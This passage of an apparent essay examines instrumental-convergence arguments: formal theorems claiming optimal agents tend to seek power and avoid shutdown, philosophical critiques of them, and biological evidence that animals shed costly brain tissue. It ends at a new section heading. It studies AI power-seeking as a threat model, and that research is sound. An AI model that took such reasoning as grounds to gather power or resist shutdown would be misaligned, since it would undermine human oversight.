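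The argument rests on the premise that resources only ever add to an agent's freedom of action and so "are never detrimental". The premise enters through the rule for what the agent holds at the next step:

$$R_{t+1} = \Big(R_t \setminus \bigcup_i R_t^i\Big) \cup \bigcup_i T_i(R_t^i, a_i, s_i).$$

Here $R_t$ is what the agent holds at step $t$, $R_t^i$ is the part it puts into region $i$, and $T_i$ is what that region returns, given the action $a_i$ and the state $s_i$. The first term is everything the agent left idle, which carries over undiminished to the next step. Idle resources therefore need no upkeep by construction, and the model can't represent an asset that consumes other resources while idle, as a brain does. The model does count the resources used to acquire something, since a venture that returns less than it uses is not a cheap lunch.

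The agent in this model also gains nothing from thinking better, because it always takes the best feasible strategy and finds it instantly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can represent intelligence enhancement only crudely, for instance by letting an agent that can normally act only every hundredth step act more often once it holds certain resources. They leave for future work the question of whether agents with limited reasoning ability would tend to seek computing power or try to become more rational. Their theorems thus support gathering resources that are free to keep, but hardly address cognition.

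### Why most reward functions favour more options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses no special notion of resources. Its setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the acts available in each state, and the probabilities that each act leads to other states. A reward function assigns each state a number. The agent receives the reward of each state it visits, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that maximizes the discounted total.

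They define the power of a state $s$ as what an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$V_R^*$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the state it is already in, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in which the agent can stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

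In the paper's main example, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It can settle permanently in either of two states in the right-hand room, but in only one in the left-hand room. Thorstad supposes that shutdown gives a reward of 3 per step, the states inside the left-hand room give 2 and those inside the right-hand room give 1, so the agent should shut down. If shutdown and one of the right-hand states swap rewards, the agent should go right unless it is very impatient. Every reward function that favours shutdown has a counterpart like this, so at least half of the possible ways to assign the same rewards to the states favour staying active.

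Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raise the figure for this example to at least three quarters, for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. The agent can settle in shutdown or in one of three other places, and each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, where survival leads to far more possible endings, perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying at once. They also extend the theory to agents that don't choose optimally, because many ways of making decisions lead to different outcomes when the objective changes.

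Turner and colleagues' proof assumes free disposal when it defines $V_R^*$ as the value of the best available path, because adding a path can never lower a maximum. An agent with a thousand paths finds the best one as easily as an agent with two, and keeping the other 999 open uses no resources. Lowering the rewards of states that keep options open wouldn't fix this, because the proof compares each reward function with versions that swap rewards between states, and for every function that penalizes open options there is another that rewards them. The energy a brain uses doesn't average out in this way, because every agent with that brain has to find the energy, whatever its goal.

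Even without costs, agents don't always favour more options. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post that explains an early version of the theory, describes a small environment with two one-way paths, one leading straight to a dead end and the other keeping a further move open. If rewards are drawn at random from one distribution that makes high rewards more common than low ones, an agent has about a 91% chance of doing best by going to the dead end. The later theorems exclude such cases by requiring that the larger set of possible futures contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one.

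This theory also treats cognition as fixed. It defines the power of a state as what a perfect reasoner could achieve from there, so an agent can gain or lose money, tools and freedom of movement, but not the ability to work out how to use them.

### Putting a price on the menu

A short calculation shows how large a cost would reverse the tendency. Suppose an agent's utilities for all outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. One act leads to a menu of $n$ outcomes from which the agent can choose, and the other leads to a single outcome. The menu carries a charge $c$. The agent knows its own utilities, so it takes the menu if the best outcome there, less $c$, beats the single outcome. If the best outcome on the menu is worth $m$, and $m$ exceeds $c$, this happens with probability $m - c$. Averaging over $m$ gives

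$$P(\text{menu}) = \int_c^1 (m-c)\,n\,m^{n-1}\,dm = \frac{n}{n+1} - c + \frac{c^{n+1}}{n+1}.$$

Without a charge, the probability is $n/(n+1)$. The post on power-seeking presents the case $n = 2$ as a game in which the agent can have candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. If the agent cares enough about the future, two thirds of reward functions favour waiting. If it cares only about the next step, half do. The table shows the probabilities with a charge included.

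| Outcomes on the menu | No charge | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.3$ | Charge at which the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 57% | 38% | 0.17 |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 99 | 99% | 89% | 69% | 0.49 |

The tendency survives small charges but not large ones. A charge of 0.17 is about a sixth of the distance between the worst and best possible outcomes, which is large for one extra option. But once the charge exceeds one half, no menu, however long, remains the more likely choice. The effect of a charge also depends on how much the outcomes differ. If an agent's utilities all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, a charge of 0.017 has the same effect on a menu of two as 0.17 has in the table.

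Upkeep often grows with the number of options. Suppose each option beyond the first lowers the menu's value by 0.01. The chance that a random agent takes the menu then peaks at 82% with nine options and falls back to 50% with 49. An agent that started with 49 options and could drop some would usually gain by doing so.

Comparing a menu with a single outcome also exaggerates the appeal of an upgrade, because most agents that could become more capable already have some choice. Suppose an agent can reach four outcomes and an upgrade would add five more. Without a charge, the upgrade helps the five agents in nine whose favourite is among the new outcomes, and the rest lose nothing. With a charge, the upgrade helps only if the best new outcome beats the best old one by more than $c$, and the chance of this falls to one half when $c$ is only about 0.02. Yet before the charge, the upgrade raises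 the average value of the best available outcome from 4/5 to 9/10. So an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want should accept a charge of up to 0.1 to keep its options open, while most agents that do know should refuse even a quarter of that.

These numbers also put a value on one piece of cognition, the ability to tell which outcome is best. An agent that can't compare nine outcomes has to pick at random and gets 1/2 on average, whereas one that can compare them gets 9/10. The ability is therefore worth 0.4, and with only two outcomes it is worth 1/6. In general its value is

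$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{n-1}{2(n+1)},$$

which is almost exactly the charge at which the menu itself stops being the likelier choice. The extra options are worth having only to an agent that can compare them. The first few options account for most of this value. Going from 9 outcomes to 99 adds only 0.09, so if comparing them takes an effort that grows in proportion to their number, the effort soon exceeds the gain.

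### Useful to have or rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) makes cost central to a philosophical criticism of instrumental convergence. He distinguishes whether something would be useful to an agent from whether pursuing it would be rational. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. Similarly, predicting whether an agent will seek cognitive enhancement requires knowing the costs and risks of seeking it and what else the agent could do, as well as how much it would benefit. For example, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and improve its mind first.

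Gallow also questions free disposal. A longer menu takes longer to consider, so an agent may reasonably prefer a curated list, and having more options than others may cause resentment. One reply is that enhancement would cost a superintelligent agent little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires. If he means that intelligence has no bearing on cost, he goes too far, because an agent that designs better computers needs less energy for the same calculation, whatever it wants. But how much it minds spending that energy depends on its goals, and an agent in a hurry may mind even a short delay.

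He then asks what an agent would do if its desires were a random draw from all possible desires. He assumes that they favour no outcome in advance, and that knowing how much the agent likes one possible world gives no clue to how much it likes another. In a one-off decision, such an agent is just as likely to prefer any act $A$ to another act $B$ as the reverse. With three or more acts, however, some have a better chance than others of being the best of all. If the strengths of its desires follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

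$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that act $A$ leads to world $W$. An act with a certain result has the full spread $\sigma$. An act that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability has half of it, because good and bad possibilities partly cancel out. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow calls the result a bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

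He sees no reason why enhancement should benefit from this bias. If anything, he argues, it leaves more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is more intelligent. But some of this uncertainty comes with anything useful the agent might learn, because information is worthless unless it might change what the agent does. That makes it a weaker reason to avoid enhancement than uncertainty about whether the enhanced agent will still reason well or want the same things, as Tětek and colleagues' results on imperfect self-modification suggest.

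The other two biases concern sequences of decisions. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or change them in a way that will make it choose $a$. If it keeps them, it gets whichever result it now likes better, so a random agent will probably keep them. This has the same form as the menu with $n = 2$, so the chance that it keeps them is two thirds when the utilities are independent and uniform. The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow imagines a series of prizes, one a day, where taking a prize ends the game. With five prizes, the first is the agent's favourite only one time in five, so it will probably wait.

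An option that leads to more choices can be more dangerous. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that leaves it no further choices, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices later, so the third bias favours it. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, resources, better technology or cognitive enhancement as such.

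Critics can object that Gallow's basic results come from one-off decisions, which leave out the actions that instrumental convergence is about, those meant to improve the agent's position later. Gallow extends the results to sequences of decisions by treating an agent that sticks to its plans as choosing once among complete plans. Any two plans are then equally likely to be the better one, but this doesn't settle how the best plan is likely to begin. Suppose there are ten plans, each certain to lead to a different result, and nine of them start with self-improvement. Each plan has a one in ten chance of being the best, so there is a nine in ten chance that the best plan starts with self-improvement.

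The objection succeeds against Gallow's broadest statement, that we shouldn't think an agent more likely than not to choose cognitive enhancement. In a decision like the one with ten plans, we should. But the objection doesn't refute his treatment of sequences, because the advantage of self-improvement in that decision is an instance of his own third bias. The remaining dispute is over how often self-improvement opens up more plans than it closes. It closes some by using time and energy, as in the case of the milk. If it uses enough time and energy, an agent may have fewer plans left after improving itself than before.

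Gallow also assumes that a random agent's desires for different outcomes are independent, which makes enhancement look less useful than it often is. Real agents usually value similar outcomes similarly, so one that likes ten paperclips will probably like eleven a little more. Such an agent can benefit from being able to push the world further in a given direction, even if the number of its options stays the same. Gallow's conclusion is safest in its weaker form, that for most of the supposedly convergent means there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely than not to pursue them.

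### Positions that power cannot rank

Tarsney defends part of the thesis while assuming less about the agent's environment than Benson-Tilsen and Soares or Turner and colleagues. He describes a position by the lotteries it makes available, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the other's lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little more probability towards whatever it prefers, the agent is almost certain to choose the first and would accept some cost or risk to get there.

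Tarsney counts cognitive self-improvement as a way of acquiring information, because it lets an agent extract more from the evidence it has. With some idealisation, his argument that free information removes no options therefore covers self-improvement too. But if the improvement uses energy, the agent loses the lotteries that needed that energy. Neither position then offers every lottery the other does, so the theorem doesn't apply. Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely if ever meet the theorem's condition, since most involve trade-offs.

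Tarsney proves that no measure of power that can rank any two positions, including those that involve trade-offs, can predict the choices of agents whose goals are completely unknown. In his proof, one position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, with the rest equally likely. The other lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, an easily pleased agent, which values nine of them at 1 and one at 0, gets an expected value of 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0, gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. A random agent's likely choice therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

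Similar trade-offs arise between kinds of cognition. An agent that faces a few possible disasters gains most from detecting and avoiding them, while an agent looking for a few rare prizes gains most from search and planning. If both abilities draw on the same limited energy or memory, nobody can say which agent has more cognitive power overall without knowing what each one wants. Each could rationally give up the ability the other depends on.

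Tarsney finds that the thesis does predict a good deal in one situation, where an agent could gain absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no expected utility maximiser could do better. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, unless seeking it is very costly or the agent already expects to do very well without it. Cognitive enhancement would be attractive for the same reason if it gave an agent a good chance of such power, much as in Bostrom's special case of the first superintelligence. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other ways of life, the thesis may predict little.

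### From usefulness to pursuit

Thorstad divides the thesis into three claims. Goal realisation is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit adds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and disastrously disempower humanity. Each claim needs more support than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

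He doubts that counting options can provide this support. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' example with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the two rooms offer, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour Dreamland. We could then make a dangerous agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, it is probably because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In that case, the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will do.

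The same difficulty applies to any attempt to measure cognition by counting mental states. A larger memory can be in more states than a smaller one, and a theorem that counts states would count each one as something the agent might want. But an agent that cares only about results in the world gains nothing from extra states that lead to the same results, and it does better without the extra memory if maintaining it uses any resources.

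Thorstad's other criticism concerns the swapping of rewards. An agent acts on the values it has, so we can't infer what it will do from the fact that most rearrangements of those values would make it avoid shutdown. The number of such rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, but Thorstad thinks this is implausible for agents that learn their values in reasonably well-chosen environments. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her, and not by mere luck. Turner has also become critical of the early theory. In 2023 he added a note to the post that explains it, calling the theory correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, because it gives a very unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

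Thorstad doesn't discuss cognition itself, but his distinctions apply to it. Better reasoning would help with almost any goal that is hard to achieve, so goal realisation is plausible. Goal pursuit also requires that agents be willing to make the sacrifices that better reasoning involves. A case in which an agent gives up cognition can therefore count against goal pursuit without affecting goal realisation. For example, a shrew whose brain shrinks before winter might well find more food with a bigger brain, if that brain needed no food itself.

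## Comparisons across species: lineages that lost brain tissue

A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Free disposal therefore fails for neural tissue, because an animal has to constantly feed even the parts of its brain it doesn't need. Comparisons across species can test whether lineages lose cognition when its benefits no longer justify the energy it uses. They include the most extreme cases of lost capability, such as animals that no longer have a brain or a head, but several of the best-known losses shrink or disappear when biologists measure them differently.

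### The upkeep of neural tissue

Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, recorded voltages in the light-sensing cells of four fly species and calculated how much energy the cells use. In complete darkness, a cell still uses energy at about 20% of its maximum rate, because it must keep pumping out ions that leak in. In a blowfly this comes to about 2 billion molecules of ATP per second, so in five seconds one idle cell uses as much energy as *Bacillus subtilis* uses to form a spore and revive.

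Energy use also rises faster than performance. In bright light, a blowfly's cell transmits about 1,000 bits per second and a fruit fly's about 200. The blowfly's cell uses about 25 times as much energy to transmit five times the information, so each bit takes about five times the energy. In the dark, it still uses about 20 times as much energy as the fruit fly's. An animal must therefore supply energy for the extra capacity even if it seldom needs it. These figures come from one type of cell, and whole brains may scale differently.

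The expensive brain hypothesis applies the same reasoning to whole animals. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) defend a version of it in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, in which a species' brain size reflects a balance between the benefits of better cognition and the energy needed to grow and maintain the tissue. Larger-brained species tend to be better at avoiding predators, and they survive more often when people introduce them to new places. But the body can't cut the brain's energy supply during a famine, because an interruption usually does lasting damage. The worst season may therefore limit brain size even where food is plentiful on average. In terms of the shedding rule, most animals can't put brain tissue away and restore it later, although a few mammals come close by shrinking their brains for the winter.

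A young animal's brain uses a great deal of energy before the animal has learned the skills to obtain that energy itself, so its parents have to provide the rest. Birds that feed their chicks in the nest do have larger adult brains for their size than birds whose chicks find their own food. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) argue in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* that limits of this kind help explain why brains became larger over evolutionary time in some classes of vertebrates and not in others. A small brain alone is therefore no evidence that a lineage lost brain tissue, because the lineage may never have had enough energy to grow a large one.

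The expensive tissue hypothesis makes the narrower claim that animals offset the energy needs of a larger brain by having less of some other energy-hungry organ, which in the original version was the gut. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* mentions a rival trade-off, in which body fat and a large brain are alternative ways to avoid starvation, since an animal can live off its reserves or be clever enough to find food. The evidence for trade-offs between organs is mixed. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* (Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues, 2023) reports that bats with larger brains have smaller testes, but that this doesn't hold for mammals in general, and that a test in small mammals found no trade-off between the brain and the length of the gut.

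### How biologists infer a loss

A comparative study starts with a family tree whose branches show how long ago species separated. Biologists measure the brain sizes of the species at the tips, using braincase volume for fossils, and work backwards to estimate those of their common ancestors. In the simplest method, they assume that brain size drifts up and down at random, so an ancestor's estimated size is a kind of average of its descendants'. If two sister species have brains of 10 and 20 grams, the estimate for their ancestor is about 14 grams (the midpoint on a logarithmic scale). Biologists would then infer one loss and one gain, even if the ancestor's brain weighed 8 grams and both lineages gained tissue.

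Whether chimpanzees have lost brain tissue since their split from humans depends on how large the common ancestor's brain was. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* (Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues, 2010) estimated its weight at 569 grams from living species alone, 426 grams when fossils were added, and 339 grams when the analysis also allowed for a general upward trend. A chimpanzee's brain weighs a little under 400 grams, so chimpanzees have lost brain tissue if either of the first two estimates is right, but gained some if the third is. The third estimate agrees best with the earliest fossils on the human side.

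Larger animals have larger brains, so most studies also correct for body size. Montgomery and colleagues fitted the line

$$\log_{10} B = 2.18 + 0.684 \log_{10} M,$$

where $B$ is brain mass in milligrams and $M$ is body mass in grams. A species' relative brain size is its distance above or below the line. If a lineage's body doubles in mass, the line predicts that its brain will grow by a factor of $2^{0.684}$, or about 1.6. A lineage whose brain grew by only half in that time has lost relative brain size, although it has more brain than before. *The impact of locomotion on the brain evolution of squirrels* reconstructs such a decline in the group that includes marmots and ground squirrels, where brain and body both grew.

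The relationship between brain and body size may not be a straight line. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found that a curve fits 1,504 mammal species better, because brain size rises more slowly with body size in large animals. A straight line therefore makes large animals' brains look too small for their bodies, and a lineage that evolved larger bodies can appear to have lost brain tissue.

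### How often brains shrank

We can't tell whether striking cases are typical without knowing how common losses are. Montgomery and colleagues provide the best count, which covers 70 branches of the primate tree.

| | Branches with a decrease | Share of evolutionary time |
|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 10 of 70 (14%) | 6% |
| Brain mass relative to body | 3 of 70 (4%) | 2% |
| Body mass | 46% | 47% |

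Primate bodies shrank about as often as they grew, but their brains seldom shrank. In all ten cases in which the brain shrank, as in the marmosets and the mouse lemurs, the body shrank too. When relative brain size fell, it was usually because the body outgrew the brain. Hardly any of these primates, therefore, clearly gave up brain tissue to save energy while the rest of the body stayed the same.

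The true number of losses is probably higher. Allowing for an upward trend lowers the estimates of ancestors' brain size, which turns some losses into gains, and a branch that covers millions of years can hide a decline followed by a recovery. Van Schaik and colleagues note that larger-brained species have more stable populations, so lineages that lost brain tissue may also have died out more often, leaving fewer descendants to measure.

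Primates are also unusual. Venditti and colleagues found that brain mass increased on more than 80% of primate branches, but only three of the ten mammal groups they tested (primates, carnivores and rodents) show a trend towards larger brains for their body size. The groups without one include bats, whales and hoofed animals. The lack of a trend doesn't mean that losses were as common as gains, since a lineage can also stay much the same for a long time. *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* describes a study of 201 species in which turtles, lizards and snakes kept low and fairly uniform numbers of neurons whatever their size. If more cognition were worth its upkeep to almost any animal, the trend towards larger brains should be much more widespread.

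### Parasites, clams and cavefish

The most complete losses occur in animals that no longer had to navigate. Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* (2026), a magazine survey of such animals, describes the myxozoans, microscopic parasites whose ancestors resembled jellyfish. They have a much simplified nervous system and have lost many of the genes for building one. Tapeworms also descend from free-living animals and became simpler as they adapted to life inside a host. The ancestors of clams and oysters were snail-like grazers with heads, which the lineage eventually lost.

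A parasite relies on its host to find food, so its own senses benefit it less while their upkeep stays the same. The barnacle *Sacculina*, which lives in crabs, fits this explanation especially well. Its larva has a small brain, which it uses to find and inspect a crab, but the adult inside the crab has none. Its ancestors were ordinary barnacles that kept their brains for life, so the lineage has lost the brain only in the stage of life that has no use for it.

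Nobody has compared the energy saved with the benefit lost for these animals, but research on cavefish comes closer. Several populations of a small Mexican river fish have lost their eyes after living in dark caves for a long time. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) measured how much oxygen the eyes and brain consume in these fish and their sighted relatives. They estimated that vision accounts for about 15% of resting energy use in a one-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish. Vision has no benefit in permanent darkness, and food is scarce in the caves, so the energy needed to maintain vision clearly outweighs its benefit. However, the fish lost only one sense, and they have more taste buds than their river relatives.

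Losing one part of the brain does not necessarily mean an overall loss. Niven and colleagues cite the reduced visual system of the blind mole rat, which lives underground, as an example of evolution trimming a redundant structure. Yet Nengovhela and colleagues list the same animal among rodents with enlarged brains, so it seems to have rearranged its cognition.

Koalas are harder to classify. Their brains are smaller and smoother than those of kangaroos and wallabies and use less energy, which suits an animal that eats toxic, nutrient-poor leaves and sleeps for up to 22 hours a day. Neuroscientist Ken Ashwell, quoted in Nautilus, infers from this way of life that koalas face few cognitive demands, but nobody has formally tested their cognition. Comparisons with living relatives also don't show how much brain tissue the koala lineage lost and how much the others gained.

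### Islands

*Myotragus balearicus*, an extinct relative of goats, lived on Majorca and Menorca without predators or competitors. For two decades it was the standard example of an animal that saved energy by shedding brain tissue, because early estimates, which compared it with larger-brained relatives, put its brain at about half the expected size. Orgebin, van der Geer and colleagues (2025) report in *Virtual endocast of the Late Miocene Hoplitomeryx matthei* that its brain was only about 17% smaller than those of mainland relatives from the Late Miocene, and that it may have inherited much of that difference from its mainland ancestor. Orgebin and colleagues still accept that the parts of its brain that handle sight and smell were reduced.

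Other island animals went both ways. Schoenberger, Wang and Edmands (2025), in *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox*, measured 287 skulls of small foxes from six Californian islands and their larger mainland relatives. They used the encephalisation quotient,

$$EQ = \frac{B}{0.12\,M^{2/3}},$$

which compares the brain mass $B$ of an animal with what one would expect for its body mass $M$, both in grams. A value of 1 is average for a mammal. Foxes on five of the islands had higher quotients than the mainland foxes. Schoenberger and colleagues set their result beside earlier ones for other island animals.

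| Island animal | Compared with | Change in EQ |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarf elephant, *Palaeoloxodon falconeri* | Straight-tusked elephant | +2.6 |
| Sardinian dog, *Cynotherium* | *Xenocyon* | +0.30 |
| Cretan deer, *Candiacervus* | Fallow deer | +0.11 |
| Channel Island fox | Grey fox | +0.09 |
| Madagascan hippopotamus, *H. lemerlei* | Common hippopotamus | +0.07 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | Early *Homo erectus* | −0.47 |
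| *Myotragus* | *Gallogoral* | −0.53 |
| *Litovoi*, a mammal from the age of dinosaurs | *Ptilodus* | −0.57 |

Even the direction of change is often uncertain. Orgebin and colleagues count the same Madagascan hippopotamus among the losses, and in their analysis the Cretan deer's brain is smaller than expected for a ruminant of its size. For *Homo floresiensis*, the small human relative from the Indonesian island of Flores, the direction depends on its weight. Montgomery and colleagues calculated that, if it descended from people like those found at Dmanisi in Georgia, its relative brain size rose assuming a weight of 16 kilograms and fell assuming 32.

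A smaller body can also raise $EQ$ without any increase in brain size. Among mainland grey foxes, brain volume rises with only about the 0.26 power of body mass. If a population shrank to two thirds of its body mass and its brains followed that rule, they would become 10% smaller. The brain size predicted by the $EQ$ formula would fall by 24%, so the quotient would rise by 18%. The island foxes' higher quotients therefore needn't mean that selection favoured more cognition. Their brains are smaller than those of mainland foxes in absolute terms.

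Only the San Nicolas foxes had a fall in their quotient. Schoenberger and colleagues suggest that food was too scarce there to support the brain because the island is small, remote and treeless. But the quotient rose on San Miguel, which is even smaller. The San Nicolas foxes also have the least genetic diversity, a sign of a small population, in which harmful changes can spread by chance. Genetic drift could therefore explain the fall in their quotient about as well as scarce food does.

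Orgebin and colleagues offer a better comparison in *Hoplitomeryx*, a five-horned ruminant that lived on an ancient island in what is now Italy, alongside crocodiles, giant eagles and several related species that competed with it. Its brain was at most moderately reduced, and its sense of smell shows no sign of reduction. We would expect this if predators and competitors make perception worth the energy it uses, but two species on two islands are too few to prove it.

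### Mountains and farms

High mountains are cold and short of oxygen, so fuelling a brain is harder there. Nengovhela and colleagues compared the skulls of 113 rodents from high and low elevations. In North American deer mice and African laminate-toothed rats, the highland animals had smaller braincases relative to skull length. A second African group showed no clear difference, but that group included only 11 skulls.

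Researchers raised some of the deer mice at sea level on the same diet, a control that few other comparisons have. These mice came from laboratory stock whose parents had lived at 4,350 or 430 metres. The difference between highland and lowland families was even greater than in the wild, so it is probably genetic. Thin air seems to make the brain or braincase slightly larger, which hides part of the inherited reduction in wild mice. Two distantly related groups on different continents changed in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But birds at high altitude tend to have larger brains for their body size, so harsh conditions don't always favour reduced cognition. No one tested whether the highland mice think less well.

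Domestication lowers the benefit of vigilance, because people feed and protect their animals, and it also lets people decide which animals breed. Older studies reported that pigs had lost 30 to 40% of their brain size, more than any other domestic species. Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024), in *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, compared 92 skulls and found an 18% difference in brain size between wild boar and mainland pigs, which wasn't statistically significant. Wild boar that grew up in captivity didn't have smaller brains than those that grew up free, so captivity is unlikely to explain the difference.

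Feral animals show whether a lineage can regain lost brain tissue. Pigs have lived wild in Australia for about 200 years, but their brains are 14% smaller than those of wild boar. Cucchi and colleagues had expected the brains to have grown again. They conclude that hunger and drought shrank them further, although the feral pigs' brains didn't differ significantly from those of domestic pigs. Feral mink, by contrast, have regained larger brains, and Sardinia's feral pigs have larger brains than the island's wild boar. Some species can therefore regain brain size in some places, but this takes many generations and depends on whether the new environment can support a larger brain.

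### Have human brains shrunk?

Many anthropologists think human brains have become smaller since the last ice age. *One Health, Two Species*, a 2025 review of ageing in dogs and humans, puts the decline at 10 to 15% over 30,000 years and attributes it to self-domestication, a proposed process in which people selected one another for friendliness. It places the reduction mainly in the limbic system, which is involved in fear and aggression. Skulls can't establish this directly, because they show a brain's volume and outer shape but not the size of structures deep inside it.

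In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) argued that the decline was much more recent. They looked for changes of trend in nearly a thousand fossil and modern skulls and found a sharp fall in brain size that began about 3,000 years ago. They explained it as a form of offloading. As societies grew, people could rely on knowledge that others held or had written down, so each person needed a smaller brain. They pointed to ants, because workers have smaller brains in some species that divide up the colony's tasks.

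Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, objected to the sample. More than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years. Only 23 came from the period of the supposed decline, and these came from places as far apart as England, China and Mali. Complex societies arose at different times in different regions, so any decline they caused should have too. When Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed parts of the data, they found that brain size had been stable for 300,000 years. DeSilva and colleagues replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that many independent observations support a reduction, and maintained that it happened within the last few thousand years.

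The objection weakens the case for the precise date, and for the explanation that depends on it, more than it weakens the older claim of a gradual decline. But even if brains did shrink, the change might have little to do with cognition. Montgomery and colleagues cite an estimate that brains shrank by 10% while bodies shrank as well. Among living people, brain size explains only a modest part of the differences in intelligence, so skulls alone can't show whether people gave up any ability to think.

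### From smaller brains to less cognition

In most of the other cases too, lost brain tissue is uncertain evidence of lost cognition. Relative brain size predicts learning and self-control across species, but the connection is weaker within a species. Teles, Melo and colleagues (2025) note in *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* that larger brains don't necessarily contain more neurons. A recent loss of 10 or 20% of brain size, as in pigs, is therefore much weaker evidence of lost cognition than the loss of a whole organ, as in *Sacculina*. Brain size also reflects perception as well as reasoning, and the aye-aye, a lemur, owes part of its large brain to its sense of smell.

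Few of these studies can show how much of a loss was due to selection. Brain-size researchers mostly have to rely on similar changes in unrelated lineages as evidence of it. By that standard, the evidence for selection is strong for parasites, which have repeatedly lost senses, moderate for mountain rodents, and weak for any single island.

### What selection shows about agents that plan

Selection responds readily to net upkeep, one of the two quantities in the shedding rule, because animals that waste energy leave fewer offspring. It responds to option value, the other quantity, only if the need for a capability returns often enough to eliminate the families that can't meet it. *Myotragus* lived without predators for millions of years, so selection could not prepare it for the people who eventually reached its islands. It died out around the time they arrived. Its reduced senses may or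 may not have contributed, but a planner that knew people might arrive would have had a reason to keep those senses at full strength.

A planner might also shed more than evolution does. An agent that can inspect itself could immediately drop a useless trait that takes little energy to maintain, like the one the ground squirrels have kept for so long. If the agent can store a description of what it removed, it may also be able to rebuild it with far less time and effort than a lineage that has to wait for the right mutations. We therefore can't infer from evolutionary losses how often planning agents would give up cognition. The losses do show that the burden of maintaining cognition can outweigh its benefits, a possibility that the theorems on power-seeking exclude by assumption.

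Instrumental convergence concerns agents with different final goals, but all lineages in effect share one goal, leaving descendants. Comparing any number of species can therefore show only how circumstances affect the value of cognition, not how goals do. Under that shared goal, primates evolved larger brains for more than 55 million years while *Sacculina* lost its adult brain, so knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to predict whether it will do better with more cognition or less.

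## Measurements within species: seasonal brain shrinkage and breeding experiments

Within a living species, biologists can scan an animal before and after its brain shrinks, or breed animals to learn faster and record what else changes. Comparisons between lineages rely on reconstructed ancestors, whose brains nobody can measure. The within-species studies use small samples, mostly of small animals, but they come closer to showing what an animal saves by having less cognition and what it loses.

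### A brain that shrinks before winter

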